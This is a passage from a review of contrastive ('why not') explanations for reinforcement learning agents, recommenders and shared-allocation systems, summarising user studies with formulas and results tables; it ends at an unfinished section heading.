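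The bars suit this question well but don't answer it directly, because they show the total reward the car expects, not the reward it gets each time. If the car collected 3 points on every step and 8 points on every fifth step, starting now, a discount factor of 0.9 would give bars of 30 and about 19.5, so the smaller reward would have the taller bar. There was also no bar for collisions. If the car stayed in its lane to avoid hitting another car, the video could show the crash it avoided, but the bars could show only the effect on the other three rewards.

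### Results of the two experiments

In the first experiment, each person saw the same format for all three drivers. The researchers recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. In the second experiment, each person saw a different format for each driver, and the researchers analysed the answers of 49 people.

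| Format | People in the first experiment | Mean correct, first experiment | Mean correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and bars | 27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Video | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Summary alone | 27 | 0.31 | – |

The combined format did significantly better than every other format in both experiments. For the first experiment, the test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person with the combined format would do better than one with bars alone about 76 per cent of the time, and better than one with video alone 81 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Bars alone and video alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.064 in the second).

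The score of 0.45 should be compared with what guessing would achieve. According to Septon, Amitai and Amir, participants could also answer that the driver was indifferent between the two behaviours. Choosing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, which is about what the summary group scored. But none of the drivers earned equal rewards for two behaviours, so "indifferent" was never correct. Someone who guessed at random between the other two answers would have scored 0.5, which is higher than the average for either bars or video but lower than the average for the combined format.

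The combined format helped most with Agent 1. Amitai and colleagues explain that this driver is hard to understand because changing lanes, its first preference, goes together with being in the right-most lane, its second. That description fits Agent 3 better, since the table of rewards shows Agent 1 earning most for the right-most lane. The general point still holds, because a car has to change lanes to get to the right-most lane, and a viewer can't easily tell which it is being rewarded for.

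The results also depended on which situations people saw. In a further experiment, the researchers selected situations at random from the simulations, so common ones came up more often. When the situations were informative, all three formats helped and did not differ significantly. People who saw only bars or only video did worse than chance when the situations were less informative, and the combined format still worked best.

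Participants liked the combined format less than its results would suggest. At the end of the second experiment, 53 per cent ranked it last and 57 per cent ranked the video first. Choosing a format by user preference would therefore have meant choosing the video, which had led to the fewest correct answers. One participant found the combination "too confusing". Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between formats. In the first experiment, the group that saw only summaries had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, and the lowest score.

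The ranking may partly reflect the order of presentation. In the second experiment, the combined format always came last, because the researchers thought it more natural to show each part separately first. By then participants had practised on two other drivers, which could have improved their scores. They may also have been tired, which could have made them like a busy screen less. Practice probably doesn't explain the higher scores, since people in the first experiment did equally well with the combined format from the start. But participants ranked the formats only in the second experiment, so there is no similar check on whether order affected the ranking.

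### What the additional bars may have contributed

People who saw only bars saw them for the action the car took. The combined format added a video and a second set of bars for the alternative, so people could compare the two actions. Some of the improvement from 0.45 to 0.64 may therefore come from the second set of bars. Being able to compare could matter a good deal because, as with the taxi, the tallest bar for a single action may stand for a reward the car would get whatever it did.

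An earlier experiment by members of the same group suggests that bars for several actions can help without a video of the alternative. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used drivers with the same three sets of rewards, plus a fourth driver that earned points only for being in the right-most lane. They showed bars for all five actions beside a still picture. Among the 127 people whose answers they analysed, those who saw bars identified the drivers' preferences significantly better than those who saw ordinary videos of the car. For the driver that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars were right 44 or 55 per cent of the time and people with videos 18 or 26 per cent, depending on how the researchers had chosen the situations.

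In the same paper's second experiment, however, 159 people judged agents that played Ms Pacman, and the bars covered only the action the agent had chosen. The bars still helped significantly, so bars for one action can be informative, at least when the agents' goals are as distinct as eating pills and chasing ghosts. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward bars may have been too well suited to a task that asked about preferences.

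The video may also have corrected a misleading impression given by the bars. The researchers used HRA, the learning method that calculates each kind of reward as if the agent would go on to pursue only that kind. A tall bar for changing lanes can therefore include lane changes the car will never make. A viewer who sees the car stay in its lane for seven steps has a reason to doubt the bar.

The experiments can't separate these explanations, because no group saw both sets of bars without the video. Such a group would show how much of the improvement came from comparing rewards and how much from seeing the outcomes. It would also help to ask participants why a driver had rejected a particular manoeuvre, since a why-not explanation is supposed to tell them that. In these experiments they judged only a driver's general priorities.

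### Why one forced action often changes little

A video of two paths is useful only if the paths differ. Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing situations by the difference in Q-value between actions, but found that this didn't work on the highway. In the situations this method selected, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path after the forced action, so the two paths were almost identical.

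Selecting by Q-values can cause another problem. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) used a Q-value measure to pick an agent's best performance in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, but several of the alternative paths reached the goal sooner than the agent's own. The paper calls this a confusing or incorrect explanation, and prefers a measure that picked a performance where every alternative was worse. That is reasonable if the aim is to show a good agent at its best, but a user deciding whether to rely on the agent also needs to see cases where the alternative would have been better.

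There is a general reason why a single action matters so little. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider an agent that acts in continuous time and chooses a new action at short intervals of length δ. During one interval it can earn only an amount of reward proportional to δ, and its situation can change only by an amount proportional to δ. They prove that

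Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δ),

where O(δ) stands for a quantity that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. If the car chooses an action ten times a second instead of once a second, forcing one action has about a tenth of the effect. As the interval approaches zero, all actions end up with the same Q-value.

The proof assumes that value changes smoothly from one state to the next. This assumption fails just before a crash, when one wrong move can be irreversible. Amitai and colleagues likewise note that the problem depends on the setting, since in some tasks the agent can't return to its original path.

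Even when the deviation has a lasting cost, doing something once can look much better than doing it repeatedly. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give the example of an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns 1 point, but half the time it leads to a bad state from which there is no way back. Abstaining earns nothing and changes nothing. The authors set the value of the bad state so that eating is slightly worse on balance, by a small amount ε. An agent that never eats has a value of 0, so the Q-value of eating is −ε, the value of eating once and then abstaining for good. If the agent eats at every opportunity, its value V satisfies

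V = −ε + (γ/2)V, and therefore V = −ε/(1 − γ/2).

With a discount factor of 0.9, this is about −1.82ε. Someone who asks "why not eat cake?" may well mean eating it every day, and then the difference in Q-value understates the loss by almost half.

Amitai and colleagues propose forcing a sequence of actions instead of one. The car would then stay in the other lane long enough for the viewer to see what happens there. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl that already allows this. The user proposes an action or a sequence of actions, the agent then follows its own policy, and the explanation compares how much each type of reward influenced the two paths.

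A car forced to hold its lane for seven steps can't brake for the lorry in front, so the video might show a crash that a sensible driver would have avoided. The bonus that van der Waa and colleagues add to the Q-values is more flexible than a forced sequence, because it lets the agent depart briefly from the user's plan.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, criticize COViz for changing only one step and offer several longer alternatives. Their system uses language models to turn a user's question into a simulation, which they tried on a set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. A user can ask what would happen if a pump stayed at a given voltage for a certain period, or if a different controller took over completely. She can also ask for more cautious or more aggressive behaviour. For this the system adjusts each action by the rule

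a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the agent's original action at step t and a′ₜ the adjusted one. Suppose the adjusted voltage was 2 on the last step and the agent's original choice is now 6. With α at 0.5 the pump goes to 4 volts, which is more cautious, and with α at 1.5 it goes to 8. The system picked the right type of explanation for 96.7 per cent of questions. This measures how well it interprets a request, not whether the answer helps anyone understand the agent.

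### Comparing two drivers

The alternative path can also come from a second agent. COViz grew out of a method for people choosing between two agents, such as two self-driving cars on the market. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) let one agent drive and check at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, the second agent takes over for a fixed number of steps, ten on the highway. The program then returns to the point of disagreement, and the first agent continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the driving agent determines which situations come up.

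The second agent continues under its own policy, so nothing directs it back to the first agent's path. The two paths can still rejoin, for instance when one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right. To filter out such cases, Amitai and Amir rank disagreements by the difference in value between the two end states, as COViz does. They put both agents' Q-values on a common scale, then add the two agents' values for each end state.

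They tested the videos on 74 people with Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Participants asked to pick the better of two agents were right significantly more often when the video showed disagreements than when they saw a separate summary of each agent, and this held for all three pairs. Separate summaries could be misleading. The best agent's summary happened to include a scene in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs, and some viewers thought the agent was indecisive.

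The highway results were less clear. Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which of two drivers showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. The disagreement videos did significantly better for one pair of drivers, mostly because the ordinary summary of one driver happened to show that driver only in the bottom lane. They did worse on one question about the other pair, though not significantly.

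The ranking formula may be part of the reason. A disagreement scores highly when both agents value one end state much more than the other, which usually means one of them has made a mistake. This works for Frogger, where one agent is better. Suppose instead that a fast driver values its own end state at 0.9 and the other driver's at 0.5, while the other driver, which prefers the right-most lane, gives the reverse values. Each end state then totals 1.4, the difference is 0, and the video leaves out a clear difference in driving style.

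Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and look specifically for differences of preference. They keep a disagreement only if both agents strongly favour their own action, both assign about the same value to the starting situation, and the value each assigns to its own end state is about the same. They then find which features of the end states differ significantly between the agents and describe them in a sentence. In their example, a car has to merge into a lane where another car is already driving. A cautious agent can slow down and merge behind the other car, while a faster one can speed up and merge in front.

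## Product recommendations and shared allocations: comparison without future returns

An online shop can rank headphones by scoring how well each pair suits the customer now, without predicting a series of future rewards. The customer can still ask why one pair ranks above another. Her question is easier to interpret than a taxi passenger's because she can point to the alternative on the screen.

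In *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*, Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues (2024) set out the questions people might ask about such a list. In one of their invented examples, a listener wonders why a music service suggested one song by her favourite band rather than another. The answer is that 85 per cent of the listeners most like her had played the first song and only 10 per cent the second. Sellers may have questions too. A musician, for example, might want to know why one of her songs ranks above another. The paper proposes these explanations as a research programme and doesn't build any.

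### Comparisons written from reviews

The task comes from a text-generation method in *Comparative Explanations of Recommendations* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The method was meant to give each item on a list a sentence from which a reader could work out the ranking. "The hotel is good" would not work because it fits most hotels on the list.

Their program compares the item's score, r, with the rating rᵢ from each of the user's past reviews. The difference, r − rᵢ, indicates how much more or less favourable the new sentence should be than the one she wrote in that review. The program picks the sentence from other people's reviews of the item that best fits these differences, and rewrites it slightly to suit the user.

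Yang and colleagues tested this by showing people the sentences for two beers and asking which beer they would choose. The sentences did little to convey the ranking. People's choices matched the actual ranking 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 56 per cent with sentences from an earlier program that made no comparisons, and 72 per cent with sentences from real reviews. In a separate test, people found the comparative sentences more helpful than those of three earlier programs.

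The program also has no information about why the recommender gave an item its score. It chooses words that fit the score, and they can be wrong. For example, it described one beer as hazy when the user had called it clear.

### Swapping aspects between two items

Yu and Hu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, look for the reason in the scores themselves. Their recommender works with aspects of a product, such as battery life or comfort, which software extracts from reviews. Each user has an attention score for each aspect, which rises with the number of times she mentions it. Each item has a quality score,

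Y = 1 + (N − 1) / (1 + e^(−ts)),

where t is the number of mentions, s is their average sentiment from −1 to 1, and N is the top of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, three favourable mentions give 4.81 and three unfavourable ones 1.19. An aspect that nobody has mentioned gets 0, so an item can lose a comparison on battery life simply because no reviewer wrote about the battery.

In the paper's example, a customer sees headphone A, with a total score of 42, above headphone B, with 40. The individual scores for B below are hypothetical, chosen to fit that total:

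| | Battery | Comfort | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's attention | 4 | 5 | 3 | |
| Headphone A (recommendation) | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| Headphone B (alternative) | 5 | 3.4 | 1 | 40 |
| A's lead, weighted by attention | −2 | −2 | +6 | +2 |

One older kind of explanation identifies the aspect that contributes most to A's score, which is the battery, with 4 × 4.5 = 18 points. Another, called CountER, finds the smallest reduction that would make A lose its place. Lowering A's comfort from 3 to 2.5 brings its total down to 39.5, so CountER identifies comfort. Neither answer could explain to the customer why A ranks above B, because B has the better battery and is more comfortable.

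Yu and Hu instead swap the two items' scores on an aspect. Swapping the price scores lowers A to 36 and raises B to 46, which reverses the order. Swapping the battery or comfort scores would widen A's lead, to 44 against 38, so the explanation is the price.

With hundreds of aspects, a program can't try every combination of swaps. It uses partial swaps, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for each aspect:

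A* = (1 − w)A + wB

B* = (1 − w)B + wA

It then adjusts the weights by small steps to minimize

Σw + λ · max(0, score(A*) − score(B*) + m).

The first term keeps the swaps few and small. The second, scaled by λ, is a penalty that is zero only when B* leads by at least the margin m. If the order has reversed, the explanation consists of the aspects whose weight is above 0.5.

That threshold can exclude a correct answer from the explanation. When only the price changes, A's lead over B is 2 − 12w, so a weight of 0.17 is enough to reverse the order. With a small margin, the program would stop near that weight and omit the price, even though it is the only correct answer. A designer could prevent this in the example by requiring a margin of more than 4 points or by testing whole swaps at the end.

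Swapping also sets a different standard from the minimal sufficient explanation used with reward decomposition, which must include enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. When the score is a weighted sum, a whole swap reduces A's lead by twice the aspect's contribution to it. Suppose A leads B by 2 points, with advantages of 3 points each in price and sound quality and disadvantages totaling 4. Swapping either advantage would put A 4 points behind, so the method would name only one of them. But 3 points don't outweigh the disadvantages of 4, and a customer who heard only about the price might reasonably prefer B.

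Yu and Hu tested the method on Amazon reviews, with between 963 and 5,586 users per product category. Necessity measures how often a recommendation fails without the aspects in the explanation, and sufficiency how often it survives on those aspects alone. Recall is the share of the aspects in users' real reviews that the explanations include. In each cell, the first figure is for CountER and the second for swapping:

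| Products | Necessity | Sufficiency | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 0.511 → 0.734 | 0.894 → 0.931 | 0.168 → 0.157 |
| CDs and vinyl | 0.526 → 0.773 | 0.921 → 0.936 | 0.176 → 0.123 |
| Films | 0.496 → 0.744 | 0.889 → 0.928 | 0.165 → 0.158 |

Swapping is clearly better at finding aspects that the recommender depends on, and slightly worse at finding those that users write about. These figures don't show whether any single comparison is right, because the program compares each recommended item with several lower-ranked ones and the tests apply to the pooled list of aspects. Results were better when the comparison was with an item further down the ranking, so the method has the most difficulty when a customer is deciding between the top two. No people judged the explanations.

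### Finding the reason in the user's history

Many recommenders store no aspects, only a record of what each user liked. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) search this record for the items that put one recommendation above another. In their example, a film service ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart*, and the explanation is that *Braveheart* would rank above *Alien* if the user had not liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. This explanation is counterfactual because it changes the input, but it compares the recommendation with one named alternative.

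A smaller, invented case shows why the alternative matters. Suppose each film the user liked adds points to the two candidates:

| Film the user liked | Points for *Alien* | Points for *Braveheart* |
|---|---|---|
| *Halloween* | 4 | 0 |
| *Star Wars* | 5 | 4 |
| *Gladiator* | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

*Star Wars* contributes most to *Alien*'s score, so a one-sided explanation would name it. But removing *Star Wars* would still leave *Alien* ahead of *Braveheart* by 5 to 4, while removing *Halloween* would put *Braveheart* ahead by 8 to 6.

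The most successful version of the method trains a neural network to estimate how strongly each liked film supports the recommendation, m_A, and the alternative, m_B, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines them as

m = m_A × (1 − m_B),

which is high only for films that support the recommendation and not the alternative. If the support were a fifth of the points in the table, *Halloween* would score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, *Star Wars* 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and *Gladiator* 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The program would remove *Halloween* first.

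During training the recommender itself stays fixed, and the network learns by minimizing a weighted sum of four terms. The most important is

−log[f_A(x·m) − f_B(x·m)],

where x·m is the user's history with each film weighted by m, and f_A and f_B are the recommender's scores for the two candidates. This term falls as the weighted history favours the recommendation more strongly. Two others reward the network if the recommendation scores well on the films that support it and badly without them. The last keeps m small, so that explanations stay short.

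Varasteh and colleagues compared each user's top item with a random one from the next nine. To test an explanation, they removed the highest-scoring tenth of the user's history, then the highest two tenths, and so on, until the recommender reversed the order of the two items. They used film ratings from MovieLens, music ratings from Yahoo, and data from the picture-sharing site Pinterest. They tested two types of recommender: matrix factorization, which describes users and items by short lists of numbers, and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it. Coverage is the share of users for whom some removal reversed the order. The one-sided method in the table, LXR, looks only for items that support the recommendation.

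| Recommender and data | Coverage, one-sided | Coverage, pairwise | Items removed, one-sided | Items removed, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, films | 72% | 80% | 33 | 24 |
| Matrix factorization, music | 78% | 81% | 11 | 7 |
| Matrix factorization, Pinterest | 74% | 77% | 11 | 9 |
| Autoencoder, films | 82% | 92% | 30 | 21 |
| Autoencoder, music | 73% | 83% | 14 | 9 |
| Autoencoder, Pinterest | 74% | 78% | 15 | 12 |

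Training on pairs gave higher coverage and shorter explanations in all six cases. An older method, ACCENT, did even better in the last case, with 86 per cent coverage and explanations of 9 items.

A great strength of these explanations is that a program can check them by rerunning the recommender on the edited history. But a list of 21 or 24 films is too long to be much use. The test also worked in steps of a tenth of a user's history, and the average MovieLens user had about 95 ratings. It could therefore seldom have found an explanation as short as the three films in the *Alien* example, which used a made-up history. Varasteh and colleagues suggest summarizing long lists, for instance as 25 Marvel action films.

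Another problem is that the list may consist of films nearly everyone likes, such as *Star Wars* and *Titanic*. A user may find it hard to imagine not having liked them, and so learn little from the explanation. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15 per cent of items from explanations, coverage fell only from 93 to 81 per cent for films with the autoencoder, but from 87 to 24 per cent for music with matrix factorization. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

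Someone choosing a film for the evening would learn nothing about *Alien* or *Braveheart* from such an explanation. It would be more useful to someone whose list has filled up with horror films because her brother used her account, since it would show her which entries to delete. Aspect swapping would help the person choosing a film more than the person cleaning up her list.

### When the alternative costs other people something

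A system that divides something among people also scores options in the present, but giving one person what she wants may take something from the others. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, explain such decisions by working out who would lose what. They presented the method at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling.

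In one scenario, seven people share a storage room with 55 units of space. Each has rated how much she values storing each of her belongings, and the system chooses the items with the highest total value. It leaves out Tal's bed, which takes up 25 units, and she asks why.

The system solves the problem again with two changes. It adds a constraint that Tal's bed must be included, and it counts every difference from the original solution. If x is 1 for an item the system originally stored and 0 for any other, and x′ is the same for the new solution, the count for each item is

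z = |x′ − x|.

The new solution then maximizes

α × (total value) − β × Σz.

The weights α and β determine whether the system prioritizes finding a good alternative or one that differs little from the original. Fewer changes make the explanation shorter. But if the designers prioritize few changes, the alternative may be worse than necessary, and the explanation will then exaggerate how much Tal's request would worsen the result. On 100 small test problems of each type, the two settings gave alternatives of the same value and length in 67 storage problems but only 9 vehicle-routing problems.

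Unlike the alternative behind a Q-value, this one keeps the user's request in force throughout, and the system rearranges everything else around it.

For Tal, the alternative looks like this:

| Person | Items removed | Value lost | Items added | Value gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal | computer, fan | 2 | bed | 4 |
| Dagan | lamp | 1 | | |
| Gefen | chair | 4 | | |
| Aviv | clothes | 2 | | |
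| Ziv | fridge, table | 8 | | |

The group would lose 17 and gain 4, a net loss of 13. Tal would be better off by 2, and the table shows that the others would bear the loss.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested these explanations on 207 computer science students, who imagined being someone in Tal's position. Besides storage, the scenarios covered assigning tasks, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles. The researchers deliberately made each outcome bad for the participant. Participants then saw a full explanation like the table above, a short one, or the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". Before and after, they rated their satisfaction with the outcome and their wish to complain from 1 to 5. Each cell gives average satisfaction, then the average wish to complain:

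| Problem | Before | Apology | Short explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Tasks | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seats | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

Both explanations worked better than the apology, although satisfaction stayed below the middle of the scale. The paper reports significant improvements for all four problems. However, the appendix to an earlier version, *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023), shows that for the task problem, the overall effect of explanation type was not quite significant for either rating (p = 0.08 and 0.07).

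Another 40 people compared the full explanation with a counterfactual one, which described what the participant could have done differently to get what she wanted. In the storage problem, the wish to complain fell further with the full explanation (to 3.05) than with the counterfactual one (to 3.81), but the two did equally well for wedding seats. The paper concludes that the full explanation also raised satisfaction more, but neither difference in satisfaction was significant.

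### Fewer complaints without more understanding

An explanation that makes people less inclined to complain may have persuaded them without informing them. This matters most when the complaint would have been justified, for instance because the system had recorded the wrong value for Tal's bed.

The short explanation gives the objection some support. For storage, it was "Total utility would decrease". The system had already found the highest possible total, so apart from ties, the same sentence would be true of any request it refused. It contains nothing about Tal's bed or the other people's belongings. Yet averaged over the four problems, people's wish to complain was 0.6 points lower after a short explanation than after the apology. The full explanation lowered it by 0.94 points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the details.

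The short sentence arguably did tell people that the system was weighing everyone's interests. If they accepted that aim, they had less reason to complain, because every outcome in the experiment was the best available. But this also means the experiment can't distinguish people who understood the reasons from people who were merely soothed. The only comprehension test asked about the problem, not the explanation, and the researchers discarded the answers of people who failed it. In the second experiment, people rated their own understanding of the storage system higher after the full explanation than after the counterfactual one, but these ratings don't show whether they actually understood it better.

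A better experiment would include some outcomes based on a mistake. If the explanation informs people, those with a good reason to complain should still want to complain after reading it. Unlike the short explanation, the full one at least gives them a chance to find the mistake, because Tal can see that the system assigned her bed a value of 4, no more than Gefen's chair.

### Giving reasons against a recommendation

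In *Why should I not follow you?*, Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020) argue that because shops have an interest in persuading customers, a recommender should also give reasons against its own suggestions. They draw on the philosopher Justin Snedegar's work on what counts as a reason against an option, and found it most practical to treat a reason against one option as a reason for a competing one.

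Their system finds reasons by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about users and products. If a user has bought a laptop with a certain operating system and the red phone has the same system, that is a reason for the red phone. For a recommendation A, the reasons against are

against(A) = (all reasons for the other options) − (reasons for A),

where the minus sign removes any reason that also applies to A. If the green phone has a long battery life and the red one doesn't, battery life is a reason against the red phone. This is the part of a why-not explanation that favours the alternative, which a seller would be most tempted to leave out.

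Polleti and colleagues ran the method on 100 requests to a system that recommends university courses. It found at least one reason in favour of 79 per cent of the recommendations and at least one reason against 85 per cent. When they tried a stricter definition, under which a reason against one option must favour every other option, the method found none.

Thirty-one students then chose a smartphone in a mock online shop. They first saw one reason for each recommended phone and made a choice, then saw a reason for and a reason against and chose again. Forty-five per cent changed their choice. Most agreed that the version with both reasons gave them more confidence in the recommendations and taught them more about the phones. The typical answer was neutral on whether it helped them understand why the system had recommended those phones. This is expected, because the reasons come from the knowledge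 graph and not from the recommender's own calculations.

The changed choices suggest that the students used the new information, which a drop in complaints can't show. But their new choices weren't necessarily better, and some might have switched anyway when asked to choose twice. Everyone also saw the one-sided version first, and the survey asked only whether the other version was better, which may have encouraged agreement.

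Most students said they were more inclined to follow the recommender's suggestions when it disclosed drawbacks. One explained, "I feel I am not being misled". A shop could exploit this by disclosing only drawbacks that no customer minds. To prevent that, a designer could require the system to give the strongest reason to choose the next product on the list, since that reason is the most likely to change the customer's choice.

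## Whether people learn more from a comparison than from one-sided reasons

A comparison leaves out whatever the recommendation and the alternative have in common, so people have less to read than with a full list of reasons. Two controlled experiments seem to give different results on whether people also learn more. In the 2009 experiment, participants understood a system better when it explained why it had reached a result than when it explained why it had not reached another. In the 2025 experiment, participants got better at a task after an AI system compared its recommendation with the choice they would probably have made themselves.

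### Why, why not, how to and what if

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami report the earlier experiment in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). Context-aware systems act on sensor readings, often without a command from the user. More than 200 people saw examples of a system inferring a result from such readings. Depending on their group, they also saw explanations that answered "why", "why not", "how to" or "what if", or no explanation. They then took a test of how well they understood the system.

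A made-up wristband can illustrate the four kinds of explanation. It measures its wearer's speed and whether her arms are swinging, and infers what she is doing:

| | Arms swinging | Arms still |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 km/h | running | cycling |
| 8 km/h or less | walking | resting |

If she is moving at 15 km/h with her arms still, the wristband infers that she is cycling. The explanations would then be:

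| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Why cycling? | Your speed is above 8 km/h and your arms are still. |
| Why not running? | Your arms are not swinging. |
| How could the result be running? | Your speed must be above 8 km/h and your arms must be swinging. |
| What if my arms were swinging? | The result would be running. |

Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. People who read "why not" explanations understood the system less well but still performed adequately.

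The wristband suggests a reason for this. Its "why" explanation contains a complete rule, so the wearer can predict the result whenever her speed is above 8 km/h and her arms are still. The "why not" explanation gives only one requirement for running, swinging arms. It omits speed, and ruling out running still leaves three other results. If there were only two possible results, ruling out one would leave the other, and "why" would have less of an advantage. This is a conjecture, because a difference in test scores doesn't show which feature of the explanations produced it.

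A general test of understanding also measures knowledge that a why-not explanation is not designed to give. If the wearer is running behind a pushchair with both hands on the handle, the wristband might report cycling. "Your arms are not swinging" would tell her why it did not report running, even if she couldn't say how it recognizes walking.

### Predicting the choice a person would make

In the later experiment, people learned to choose exercises for fictional characters. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI system recommends pilates from a list of seven exercises.

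The one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: it is gentle enough for Natalie, it builds muscle and improves flexibility, and people usually do it indoors in groups. The comparison first states that many people would choose resistance training for her. It then states that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out intensity and Natalie's preferences because they don't favour either exercise.

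Nobody has asked a question at this point, so the system can't infer the alternative from one. It predicts what a person would choose without help. To build the prediction, Buçinca and colleagues asked 20 people to choose exercises for five characters each. Every choice ranked one exercise above six others, so the 100 choices gave 600 comparisons between pairs. A program then looked for the weights that best reproduced these comparisons in a formula of the form

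score(x, y) = Σ w_c · g_c(x, y), summed over every aspect c.

Here x is the character, y is the exercise, g_c measures how well the two fit on aspect c, and w_c is the weight of that aspect. The aspects cover intensity, the three possible goals (fitness of the heart and lungs, muscle and flexibility), and whether the character prefers to exercise indoors or outdoors, alone or with others. For example, the penalty for an exercise that is too hard is

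g = min(0, capacity − demand),

so an exercise that demands 8 units of effort from someone capable of 6 gets −2, and one that demands 5 gets 0.

The researchers derived a second set of weights from 322 comparisons made by a specialist in human movement. When the AI is right, it recommends the exercise that scores highest under the specialist's weights. The alternative is whichever other exercise scores highest under the ordinary people's weights.

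The system then subtracts one exercise's weighted scores from the other's, using the specialist's weights. This works as in reward decomposition, with aspects of a single choice in place of kinds of future reward. For Natalie, the weighted scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Muscle | Flexibility | Intensity | Preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates (recommendation) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
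| Resistance training (alternative) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The language model GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences and added the everyday knowledge that connects them to the character, for example that cardio helps people lose weight.

The model predicted individual people's choices only roughly. Given two exercises, it correctly predicted which one a person would prefer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For about 37 per cent of characters, it produced a different comparison from the usual shortcut of taking the system's own second-best option.

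Another difficulty is that the model of ordinary people often gave the same first choice as the specialist. In a test on 50 new characters, the two sets of weights put the same exercise first in 60 per cent of cases. When this happened in the experiment, the system used the people's second choice as the alternative but still presented it as what "many people" would choose. The explanation then corrected a mistake that, according to the model, most people would not make.

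### What 628 people learned about exercise

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the answers of 628. Each person chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters with one of five kinds of support, and finally for five more without help. The AI was right for 10 of the 14 characters. The researchers measured learning by performance on the last five characters, adjusted for performance on the first five.

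In one group, the system compared its recommendation with a randomly picked alternative instead of the predicted choice. In another, people chose first, and the system compared its recommendation with their actual choice. If they had chosen the recommended exercise, they got a one-sided explanation. The group sizes in the table are derived from the paper's test statistics.

| Support | People | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, without support |
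|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 31% | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 138 | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison, random alternative | 146 | – | 41% |
| Comparison, person's own choice | 132 | 57% | 43% |
| Comparison, predicted choice | 125 | 56% | 47% |

People who saw comparisons with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was modest, at 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. A randomly chosen person from the comparison group would do better than one from the other group about 60 per cent of the time. The test came straight after the practice, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

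The comparison didn't noticeably reduce people's accuracy while they had the AI's help. The 56 and 58 per cent in the table do not differ significantly, though the margin of error does not rule out a small loss. Both groups would have been right more often, 71 per cent of the time, if they had accepted every recommendation.

The researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent, but only from the groups with AI support, which probably made those groups look somewhat better than the group without it. The exclusions don't affect the comparison between one-sided and contrastive explanations, because the same rule applied to both.

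The format also changed how people felt about the task. Those who saw a comparison before choosing, with either the predicted or a random alternative, felt freer in their decisions than those who saw one-sided explanations, and about as free as people with no AI. People who chose first and then read why the AI preferred something else felt less competent, and less connected to the AI, than those who saw the predicted comparison. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so anyone who chooses a format by asking people whether it taught them anything could easily choose the wrong one.

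The benefit was also uneven, going mostly to people who were already willing to weigh evidence against their own views. Participants had filled in a questionnaire on this willingness before the experiment. With the predicted comparison, those with high scores on the questionnaire got 52 per cent of the later questions right and those with low scores 42 per cent. With one-sided explanations, the figures were 40 and 38 per cent.

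### Why the two results can differ

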